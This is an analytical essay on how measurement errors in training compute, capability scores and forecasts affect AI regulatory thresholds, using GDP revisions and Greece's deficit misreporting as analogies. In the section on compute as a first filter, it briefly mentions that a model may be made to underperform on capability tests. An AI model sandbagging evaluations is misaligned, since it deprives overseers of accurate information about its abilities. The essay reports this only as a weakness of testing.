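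### A legal limit at 3 percent of GDP

Under Taylor's formula, a central bank that overestimates the output gap by one percentage point will set its interest rate half a point too high, but it can correct the mistake at a later meeting. A legal limit leaves less room for such errors. The EU treaties limit a government's annual deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue, to 3 percent of GDP. A country above the limit may enter the "excessive deficit procedure", in which the other governments tell it to reduce the deficit by a deadline and can eventually penalise it if it uses the euro. Governments may excuse an excess that is small and temporary, so exceeding the limit, like exceeding the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, does not by itself decide the outcome.

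Revisions to GDP can move a country across the EU's deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP even if the amount it borrows stays the same. In 2006 Greece announced that its economy was about 25 percent larger than it had reported. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, eventually accepted an increase of 9.6 percent. A revision of that size would lower a deficit from 3.2 percent of GDP to 2.9 percent.

Errors in the deficit itself did more damage. EU governments closed a deficit procedure against Greece in June 2007 because it had reported a deficit of 2.6 percent for 2006. By November 2010, Eurostat's figure for 2006 was 5.7 percent. Greece had therefore been a false negative, and governments didn't open a new procedure until April 2009.

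The most famous restatement concerns the deficit for 2009:

| Date | Deficit for 2009 (% of GDP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 3.7 | Greek government's plan for the year |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | Estimate after a change of government |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First full-year figure; Eurostat published it with a reservation |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Figure after Eurostat's inspections; Eurostat withdrew its reservation |

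All four figures are above the 3 percent limit, so this restatement did not change whether Greece had exceeded it. It showed how far above the limit Greece was and that its accounts could not be trusted. Lenders demanded much higher interest, and in May 2010 Greece needed a rescue loan of €110 billion.

The first figure was a plan made when the year had barely begun, so part of the change reflected events later that year. The European Commission's report of January 2010 blamed the economic crisis and overspending in an election year as well as accounting decisions. The figures for 2008 are better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Greece first reported its deficit as 5.0 percent. Greece raised the figure to 7.7 percent in October 2009, and a year later Eurostat put it at 9.4 percent. The Commission found poor statistical methods and deliberate misreporting,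 and criticised the statistical office's lack of independence from the finance ministry. Part of the last increase for 2009 came from Eurostat's disputed decision to include several state-owned companies in the government's accounts.

In 2004, Greece's reported deficit for 2003 rose from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP within six months, and the European Commission asked for stronger powers to check national figures. Governments agreed to much less than it wanted. They relented in July 2010, when a new regulation let Eurostat inspect the accounts of public bodies in any country whose data looked seriously unreliable. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for euro members that misreport their deficit or debt, whether on purpose or through serious negligence. In 2015, Spain became the first country to pay such a fine, about €19 million, after the region of Valencia misreported its spending.

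Greek prosecutors accused Andreas Georgiou, the statistician who had led the work on the 15.4 percent figure, of inflating the deficit. Eurostat stood by his numbers. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending them to Eurostat without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

### How far the comparison holds

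AI data lack most of what makes GDP revisions manageable, including a legal right to obtain the underlying data. American companies must by law answer the economic census that the Bureau of Economic Analysis relies on, and since 2010 Eurostat has been able to check the data behind the totals a government reports. The European Commission can demand documents from AI providers, but Epoch AI and other outside estimators cannot.

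National accountants also work from a detailed international manual. When they change their definitions, which can have large effects, as the investment figures for the 1990s show, they announce the change and usually recalculate earlier figures to match. The European and Californian rules for counting training compute are vague enough that two honest developers could report different totals for identical training runs.

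BEA also announces its release dates in advance, though they can slip. After a government shutdown, it published its first GDP figure for the third quarter of 2025 on 23 December, almost three months after the quarter ended. METR's correction to Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute followed no schedule, and for most secret models no final figure is ever published. Mankiw and Shapiro's test needs many pairs of first and final figures, so researchers can't yet run it on outside estimates of compute.

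AI regulators have an easier task than GDP statisticians in one respect. Fixler and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the true value of GDP, which is why BEA refers to the reliability of its estimates rather than their accuracy. But anyone with a developer's records can usually calculate a model's training compute closely, once people agree on what to count. Legal access to records would therefore improve compute figures more than it improves GDP estimates.

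Capability measures have more in common with the output gap. The AI Act's "most advanced" standard moves with the frontier, and estimates of how fast the frontier is moving depend heavily on the newest few models. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a trend at the end of a sample, so later models may show whether it was a lasting change or a brief catch-up, even if nobody revises past measurements.

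Manipulation is a danger in both fields, even when no one reports a false number. In 2001 Greece arranged currency swaps with the bank Goldman Sachs at artificial exchange rates, which lowered its reported debt without lowering what it owed. Eurostat did not add the swaps back to Greece's debt until November 2010. A developer that published a synthetic dataset just to lower its compute total under the EU's guidelines would be doing something similar.

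## Forecasts built on scaling trends

Legislators choosing a threshold want to know when models will become dangerously capable and how many models a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will cover a few years later. Forecasters usually answer these questions by extending a scaling trend, so errors in past compute and capability data carry over into the forecast, where they can grow.

### From compute to a date

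A forecaster fits capability or pretraining loss against training compute for past models, extrapolates compute, and reads off the date when the fitted line reaches a chosen level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the line

C_m = k × ln F + b

C_m is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training algorithms. The capability values combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using Epoch AI's method for the ECI. They are on a smaller scale than the ECI, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

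Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better algorithms added about 0.30 units a year with compute held fixed. If training compute also grows 4.5 times a year, the midpoint of the usual estimate of four to five, it adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.55 units a year. This matches the trend they found among leading models. Extending that trend for three years, they forecast a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, equivalent to a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30 weeks).

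The same line gives an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. A yearly rise of 0.297 in b is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so a developer would need only a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for this factor, mainly because they are unsure of the slope, k. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models give a slope of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain.

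How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in 15 months. The same tenfold drop would take 20 months at a fourfold yearly gain and nine months at a twentyfold gain. Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public, assumes that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that if dangerous models soon need much less compute, unmonitored clusters will be large enough too.

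### What random error does to the slope

Random errors in compute partly cancel when a forecaster averages over many models, but they don't cancel in a fitted slope. They spread the points sideways without moving them up or down, so the same rise in capability appears to need a wider range of compute. The line comes out too flat:

fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Here x is the logarithm of true compute and u is the random error in measuring it. Adding more models of the same kind makes the estimated slope more precise, but it remains too flat.

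The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the error in measured compute has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), close to that of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the fitted slope is 0.92 times the true slope (1/1.09). If their true compute varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the fitted slope is 0.64 times the true slope (0.16/0.25). The table starts from the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, treats 0.168 as the true slope, and holds annual growth at 0.55 units for capability and 4.5 times for compute.

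| Spread of true compute (orders of magnitude) | Share of true slope recovered | Fitted k | Implied yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no error | 1.00 | 0.168 | 6 times |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.154 | 8 times |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.108 | 37 times |

A forecaster who underestimates k attributes to algorithms some of the progress that came from compute, and the error grows quickly because k is in an exponent. The risk is greatest in studies that include only leading models, because those models tend to have similar amounts of compute and the least reliable estimates of it. Ho and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fitting k to Llama models, for which Meta has published the size and the amount of training data. Their estimate still has a wide range for other reasons, such as the small number of models. They are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1, which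 they can't explain.

### What a growing bias does to the trend

A constant bias does little harm to a trend. If every compute estimate is three times too high, the line moves sideways but keeps its slope. A bias that grows over time changes the slope, and there is reason to expect one because outside estimates for recent secret models have mostly needed correcting downwards.

Suppose compute estimates are accurate at first but drift to three times the true value over two years. This error multiplies apparent annual growth by √3, or 1.73. If true compute grows 2.6 times a year, recorded compute grows 4.5 times. After two years, the largest run is recorded at 3 × 10^26 but actually used 10^26. A forecaster who extends the recorded trend will expect a run of 10^27 in about ten months, but at the true rate it will take about 29 months.

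Capability forecasts are less affected, as long as the forecaster uses the same flawed series throughout. The series overstates the growth of compute and understates the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, so the two errors cancel. They no longer cancel if the forecaster combines the fitted line with better information about future compute, such as a developer's disclosed plans. If the true growth of compute is 2.6 times a year, that forecast would show capability rising at only 64 percent of its actual pace.

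The drift also hides algorithmic progress. If compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year rather than 4.5, the estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency rises from sixfold to about tenfold, and the share of progress due to algorithms rises from 54 to 71 percent. That would fit Kaplan's view that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. But showing that the bias has grown this way would require years of disclosed compute totals.

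### The Chinchilla law and its correction

Fitting errors can spoil a forecast even if the compute data are perfect. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and training data. They concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Its 70 billion parameters and roughly 20 training tokens per parameter became the field's standard reference.

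They used three methods. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, and in another they varied the size within a fixed compute budget. For the last, they fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, which gave them the loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five outliers and fitted the formula to the other 240 runs. The last two rows of the table apply both fits to cases relevant here.

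| | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Least compute for a loss of 1.90 (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Loss for a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original fit recommended 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The DeepMind paper reported β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and this rounding raised the B/D^β term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens. The fitting software also stopped before it reached the best values, because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors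 confirmed this.

The early stop also made the fit look far too certain. DeepMind gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500.

For a forecaster, the mistake was large. The two fits disagree by a factor of 21 about the compute needed for a loss of 1.90. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, that amounts to two years, and the two answers lie on opposite sides of the EU's 10^25 line. By the original fit, a model of Llama's size would have a loss of 1.81, slightly below the minimum that the replication allows for any model. (The standard error of that minimum is 0.03, so it isn't a firm limit either.)

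*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original Chinchilla method and results in various ways and found that the main guidance held. It also describes attempts to explain why an influential 2020 scaling law gave different advice about model size and the amount of training data. One reason was that the 2020 law did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

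In 2026, Czech and colleagues reported systematic biases in the method that uses fixed compute budgets, which had seemed to be one of the sound ones. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which cites their work, deals with a wider problem, the Rashomon effect, in which very different curves fit the same data about equally well. *Skaling* (2026) shows why a good fit is weak evidence about the future. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, yet its error was about three times as large for distant extrapolations as for runs inside the fitted range. The paper's new formula halved the error inside the range but barely reduced the error for distant extrapolations.

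Even the corrected fit is imprecise at the scale of today's thresholds. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, the fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. If an analyst infers a secret model's training compute from its parameter count, that range alone allows a tenfold difference in the estimate.

### How many models will cross the lines

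The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts from total computing power and works down to individual models. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of a projected rate of 3.4, based largely on chip supply, and the historical rate of 6.3 in Epoch AI's database. They assigned 40 percent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

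They then divided the training compute among models. The largest run took between 5 and 50 percent of the year's total, and models within a factor of ten of it took about 90 percent. Their program drew models at random until it had used up the compute, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The median number of models above 10^26 was 7 by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026.

The forecast relies on outside estimates in several places, including the historical growth rate and the starting point. The simulation takes the largest model of 2024 to be GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that OpenAI has not published. If every estimate were three times too high, a model recorded at 3 × 10^25 would really have used 10^25, so the true count above 10^25 would be the forecast count above 3 × 10^25. The approximate count in the table comes from interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the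 published medians for the two lines and the median of 27 for 10^27.

| Line (FLOP) | Median forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | If all compute figures are twice too high | If they are three times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 (103 to 306) | 133 | 118 |
| 10^26 | 81 (45 to 148) | 58 | 48 |

A threefold error would cut the count at the American threshold by about 40 percent, and at the European threshold by less than 30 percent. Both new medians still lie inside the original intervals, though the American median, 48, is close to the lower bound. Other assumptions matter as much. When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on the two growth rates, the median for 10^25 ranged from 150 to 195. When they gave smaller models a much larger share of the compute, it rose to 359.

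Lower compute per model could even mean more models above the threshold. If the chips exist and developers have used them for more, smaller runs, the same total compute produces more models. The recalculation instead assumes that the total was overestimated too. In a simplified example from Kumar and Manning, reducing the largest run's share of training compute from 50 to 5 percent raises the number of models in each size class from about 5 to about 56. Anthropic's December disclosure doesn't settle which case applies, because the company didn't give its total training compute or its number of runs.

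Their other forecast is less exposed to this kind of error. They expect a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, the ratios between models stay the same and so does this count.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and every historical count fell within their 90 percent intervals. This is a weak test, though they call the result considerable evidence for the forecast. They chose the model's settings using data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years being predicted. They also used a recent copy of the database, with compute estimates that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

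### Scoring a forecast on the data of its day

Economists know this problem well. Stark and Croushore describe an imaginary analyst, Frank, who builds a simple model of output and inflation and wrongly concludes that it is better than a published rival. When he tests it on the late 1970s, his typical errors are 4.36 percentage points for output growth and 1.53 for inflation, compared with 4.85 and 1.90 for the rival. The two models are the same, but the published forecasts used the figures available at the time, while Frank used figures that statisticians had been revising for 20 years.

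A fair test therefore gives each method only the data that its author could have had. Stark and Croushore found that this restriction matters more for some quantities than others. From 1965 to 1999, the typical error for output growth was almost the same with revised data (3.63 points) as with real-time data (3.61), but for inflation it was 1.35 with revised data and 1.73 with real-time data. They think this is mainly because inflation persists from one quarter to the next, so forecasts of it depend more heavily on past inflation. AI capability trends are persistent too, which suggests that forecasts of them will be sensitive to revisions.

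The evaluator also has to decide which version of the outcome counts. The first figure for US output growth in early 1977 was 5.2 percent. Revisions had raised it to 9.6 percent by 1981 and lowered it to 5.0 percent by 2000. A forecast of 9 percent would have looked poor in 1977, excellent in 1981 and poor again in 2000. Stark and Croushore compared three choices: the latest figures, the last figures before a major overhaul of the accounts, and the figures published a year later. They found no agreed answer in the literature. It matters most that the evaluator chooses before seeing which forecast did best.

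Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster expected a score of 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The recorded outcome was 66.3 percent when Epoch AI wrote the review, but Epoch AI later changed it to 72.6 percent. This doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast of 40 percent was almost exactly right.

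Rival forecasts need to be compared using the same data, cut-off date and outcome. Even then, Federal Reserve economists Todd Clark and Michael McCracken showed in 2009 that predictable data revisions, such as those that remove noise, can invalidate the usual tests of whether one forecaster is significantly more accurate than another.

Forecasting AI progress is also harder because the newest models may be secret. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was clearly more capable than the company's best public model. An evaluator who later adds the August and September models to the data would be testing an October forecast against a trend that outsiders could not have seen at the time.

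### Were forecasters too cautious?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

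Most of his results would survive any likely revision:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | A cut of 62 points |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | A cut of 30 points |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 | A delay of more than eight months |
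| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | A cut of 1.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | A cut of 10%, with no growth after July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion | A cut of over 40% |

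The benchmark results are the least vulnerable to measurement error. Wrong answer keys and leaked questions can change a score by ten points or more, but not by 62. The mathematics result doesn't depend on a score. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

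The time-horizon result is also fairly secure. If METR's largest reduction for the 50 percent horizon also applied at 80 percent, models would have reached three hours about two and a half months later, by early summer instead of April, which is still well ahead of the forecast. But Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, could prove right or wrong. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its evaluations in November, and Todd doesn't specify whether the old or the new tasks will decide the outcome.

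The share of work tasks is the weakest of the six results. The gap is only 1.7 points, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as AI help. A somewhat stricter definition could turn an underestimate into an accurate forecast. Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he counts this as correct. Statisticians will keep revising the GDP figures behind that judgement. The first estimates could easily miss an effect of one percentage point on a single quarter's growth, though they would probably show a very large effect.

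The ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that most people were too cautious, because the groups made their forecasts at different times. The researchers answered in December 2024. Todd published informal projections in March 2025 and made formal forecasts from August 2025 as a member of the LEAP forecasting panel. A forecaster in August 2025 had seen eight more months of progress than one in December 2024. The comparison is fairest where different groups forecast the same benchmark score at about the same time.

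Forecasters had good reason to hedge, given the evidence available in early 2025. Todd explains that he couldn't tell then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ho and colleagues later dated the change to April 2024, when progress on their capability scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who used the midpoint of those rates would have been about six months behind after two years. Even with data from most of 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just under the twofold increase they had set as their criterion for detecting an acceleration. Their method also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

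Todd's other explanation is that he misinterpreted accurate benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12 percent. On an S-shaped curve, it is closer to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because the odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected this mistake at the end of 2025.

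## Is the fault in the measurement or in the metric?

Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were wrong by more than any data revision could explain. Similarly, a threshold can miss dangerous models even when the measurements are accurate. The four assumptions behind the claim that measurement error undermines thresholds therefore need to be tested separately. They are that errors are large compared with the distance between models and the threshold, that many models lie near the threshold, that mistakes have real consequences, and that better measurement would prevent them.

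### Errors and distances

An outside compute estimate with Epoch AI's best grade must differ from the threshold by a factor of 3 before the chance that the model is on the other side falls to 5 percent. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, every estimate between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 is therefore in doubt. For estimates with the worst grade, the doubtful range runs from 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27, which includes nearly every model a legislator would care about. If a developer's own estimate meets the EU's 30 percent margin, it is in doubt only between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

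Claude Opus 4 supports the premise, since 10^26 falls in the middle of Epoch AI's range for it. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 do not, because all reasonable estimates for each model fall on the same side of its nearest threshold. A very poor measurement can be good enough if the model is far from the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, but that would still put the model over a hypothetical 12-hour limit.

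### Crowding near the line

The evidence for crowding is good at 10^25, where Epoch AI had 22 unresolved cases in mid-2025, but weaker at 10^26. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, many considerably so.

A developer that improves its algorithms instead of enlarging its runs can stay near the line for years, and the counting method then matters each time it releases a model. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method "not critical" because the compute for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. They reason that a twofold error equals only six months of growth and that a developer's next leading model will cross the line anyway, which would make crowding a minor problem. But growth at that rate from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023 would have put a leading model at about 1.3 × 10^27 by March 2026, and Anthropic reached the frontier that year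 with some models below 10^26.

### What a mistake costs

Greece is the clearest case of a harmful mistake, because an understated deficit kept it out of the EU's deficit procedure for nearly two years.

AI has no comparable case yet. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But California's definition of a reportable incident would have excluded it at any compute threshold, so the incident is weak evidence that the metric is at fault.

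The harm from a mistake also depends on what the duties achieve. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. When an American state misses a model, the public therefore loses information more than protection. Missing a model does more harm in the EU, where the developer also avoids mandatory testing and risk mitigation.

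### What better measurement would fix

Access to developers' records would remove most of the error in outside estimates of compute, but it would not determine what belongs in the total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that measurement cannot settle. If a developer tries an experimental training technique that adds nothing, does the compute count? If a model keeps learning after release, is running it a form of training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should a small model built to that design also be covered?

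As with the output gap, perfect data would leave the harder problem unsolved, because a regulator could know exactly how much compute was used to train a model and still know little about how dangerous it is.

### Why an exact count can mislead

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations between training compute and risk. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. Uncertainty builds up along such a chain. If each correlation were 0.9 and the variation at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or 0.73. Compute would then account for only about half the variation in risk (0.73² is 0.53), even with no measurement error.

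Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship is imperfect and, worse, keeps changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model 22 times its size.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's size doesn't measure its training compute. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the Llama, a ratio of about five. The leaderboard's tests were also public, and leaked questions raise weak models' scores most. Still, later estimates of algorithmic efficiency confirm that better data and training methods let developers reach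 a given capability with less compute.

Hooker's argument about what happens after pretraining has held up better. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn the figure could be wrong. A dense model of that size would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

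Anthropic's figures show the same thing across several models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, at 137. These comparisons are strong evidence against a limit on loss or on pretraining compute alone, but weaker evidence against the European and Californian compute totals, which include at least some of the compute for reinforcement learning.

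Training totals exclude the compute that a model uses when it works on a task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating that many tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of 10^26. That compute can determine whether the attack succeeds, yet adding it to the legal total would hardly change the total.

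Proxy error can also produce false positives. Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM, a biological model, used about six times the US executive order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for such models but showed no clear sign of posing more risk than earlier ones. Two models with the same compute also fall under the same rule, even if only one has had safety training.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If most advances work like this, developers with the largest runs will tend to stay ahead, and compute will remain useful for ranking models of the same date. A fixed threshold would still become outdated,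 because the capability of models trained with 10^26 FLOP would still rise every year.

Even models from the same date can differ in how efficiently they use training compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If its advantage were threefold, a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be as capable as a competitor's model trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but only the competitor's model would exceed the American threshold.

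### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend the threshold as an easy way to decide which models deserve closer study. They argue that crude measures should trigger light duties such as notification and testing, and that the test results should determine any more demanding safeguards. They compare this with American environmental regulation, where officials carry out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

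Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, reach the same view by comparing compute with capability tests. The tests are closer to what the law is meant to address, but they are expensive, have no agreed standard, and are run after the developer has paid for the training. A developer may also have trained the model on the test questions or made it underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them triggered regulation.

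If the threshold is only a filter, a false positive costs little, because the tests will clear the model. A false negative is worse, because nobody is obliged to test the model at all. The share of dangerous models that the whole system catches is

share caught = share that pass the compute line × share of those that the tests detect

If 90 percent of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the tests detect 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent of dangerous models. If only 60 percent exceed the threshold, the system can catch at most 60 percent, however good the tests are. The defence therefore holds only if the threshold misses few dangerous models and the tests are actually run.

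Later developments have weakened part of the 2024 argument about missed models. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent, for the large models they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent for all training after pretraining, and xAI has since suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining.

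Heim and Koessler also expected that later training would not let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. But o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index, ahead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained with several times as much compute. This doesn't strictly refute their prediction, because the difference in compute is smaller than "orders of magnitude". Still, a pretraining compute threshold set between the two models would cover GPT-4.5 and miss o1, the stronger model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster rise in the best ECI score since April 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

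Hooker and the filter's defenders cite the same estimate, that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. Hooker concludes that the threshold is misleading, while Heim and Koessler see a reason to set it about a factor of ten lower as a safety buffer. At the lower end of the estimate, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one that needed 10^26. A lower threshold would catch that model but would also cover many more harmless ones. In 2026, the American laws missed models whose compute had been counted correctly, which suggests that their threshold has no such buffer.

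The second stage is stronger in Europe, where testing is mandatory, than in the American states, which rely largely on companies' own safety frameworks. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a threshold is ineffective if regulators can't tell when a model has crossed it, and California doesn't require developers to tell the state when one has.

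Developers sometimes volunteer for closer study without being selected by the filter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic chose to give the evaluators unusually deep access to evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

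Compute was a practical metric partly because of how the AI industry worked at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict the results from scaling laws. The more capability comes from sources other than scaling up, the less regulators can learn from these methods.

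### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers rather than to models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would have covered OpenAI whether or not o1-mini counted as a large model. They could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

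Measurement error is less of a problem here because the leading companies are far above the $1 billion threshold. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on research compute alone in 2025, so that figure would have to be more than nine times too high for its actual spending to fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than the models do.

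A company just below the leaders would still raise difficult accounting questions. Suppose it buys $2 billion of chips that last five years and spends $500 million on research. If it counts the chips when it pays for them, its total is $2.5 billion. If it spreads their cost over five years, its total is $900 million and the law does not cover it. The company may also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so someone must divide the cost between the two. This is especially hard at Google and Meta, whose AI laboratories sit inside much larger businesses, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Anthropic's proposal to report how it allocates compute would help if other companies did the same.

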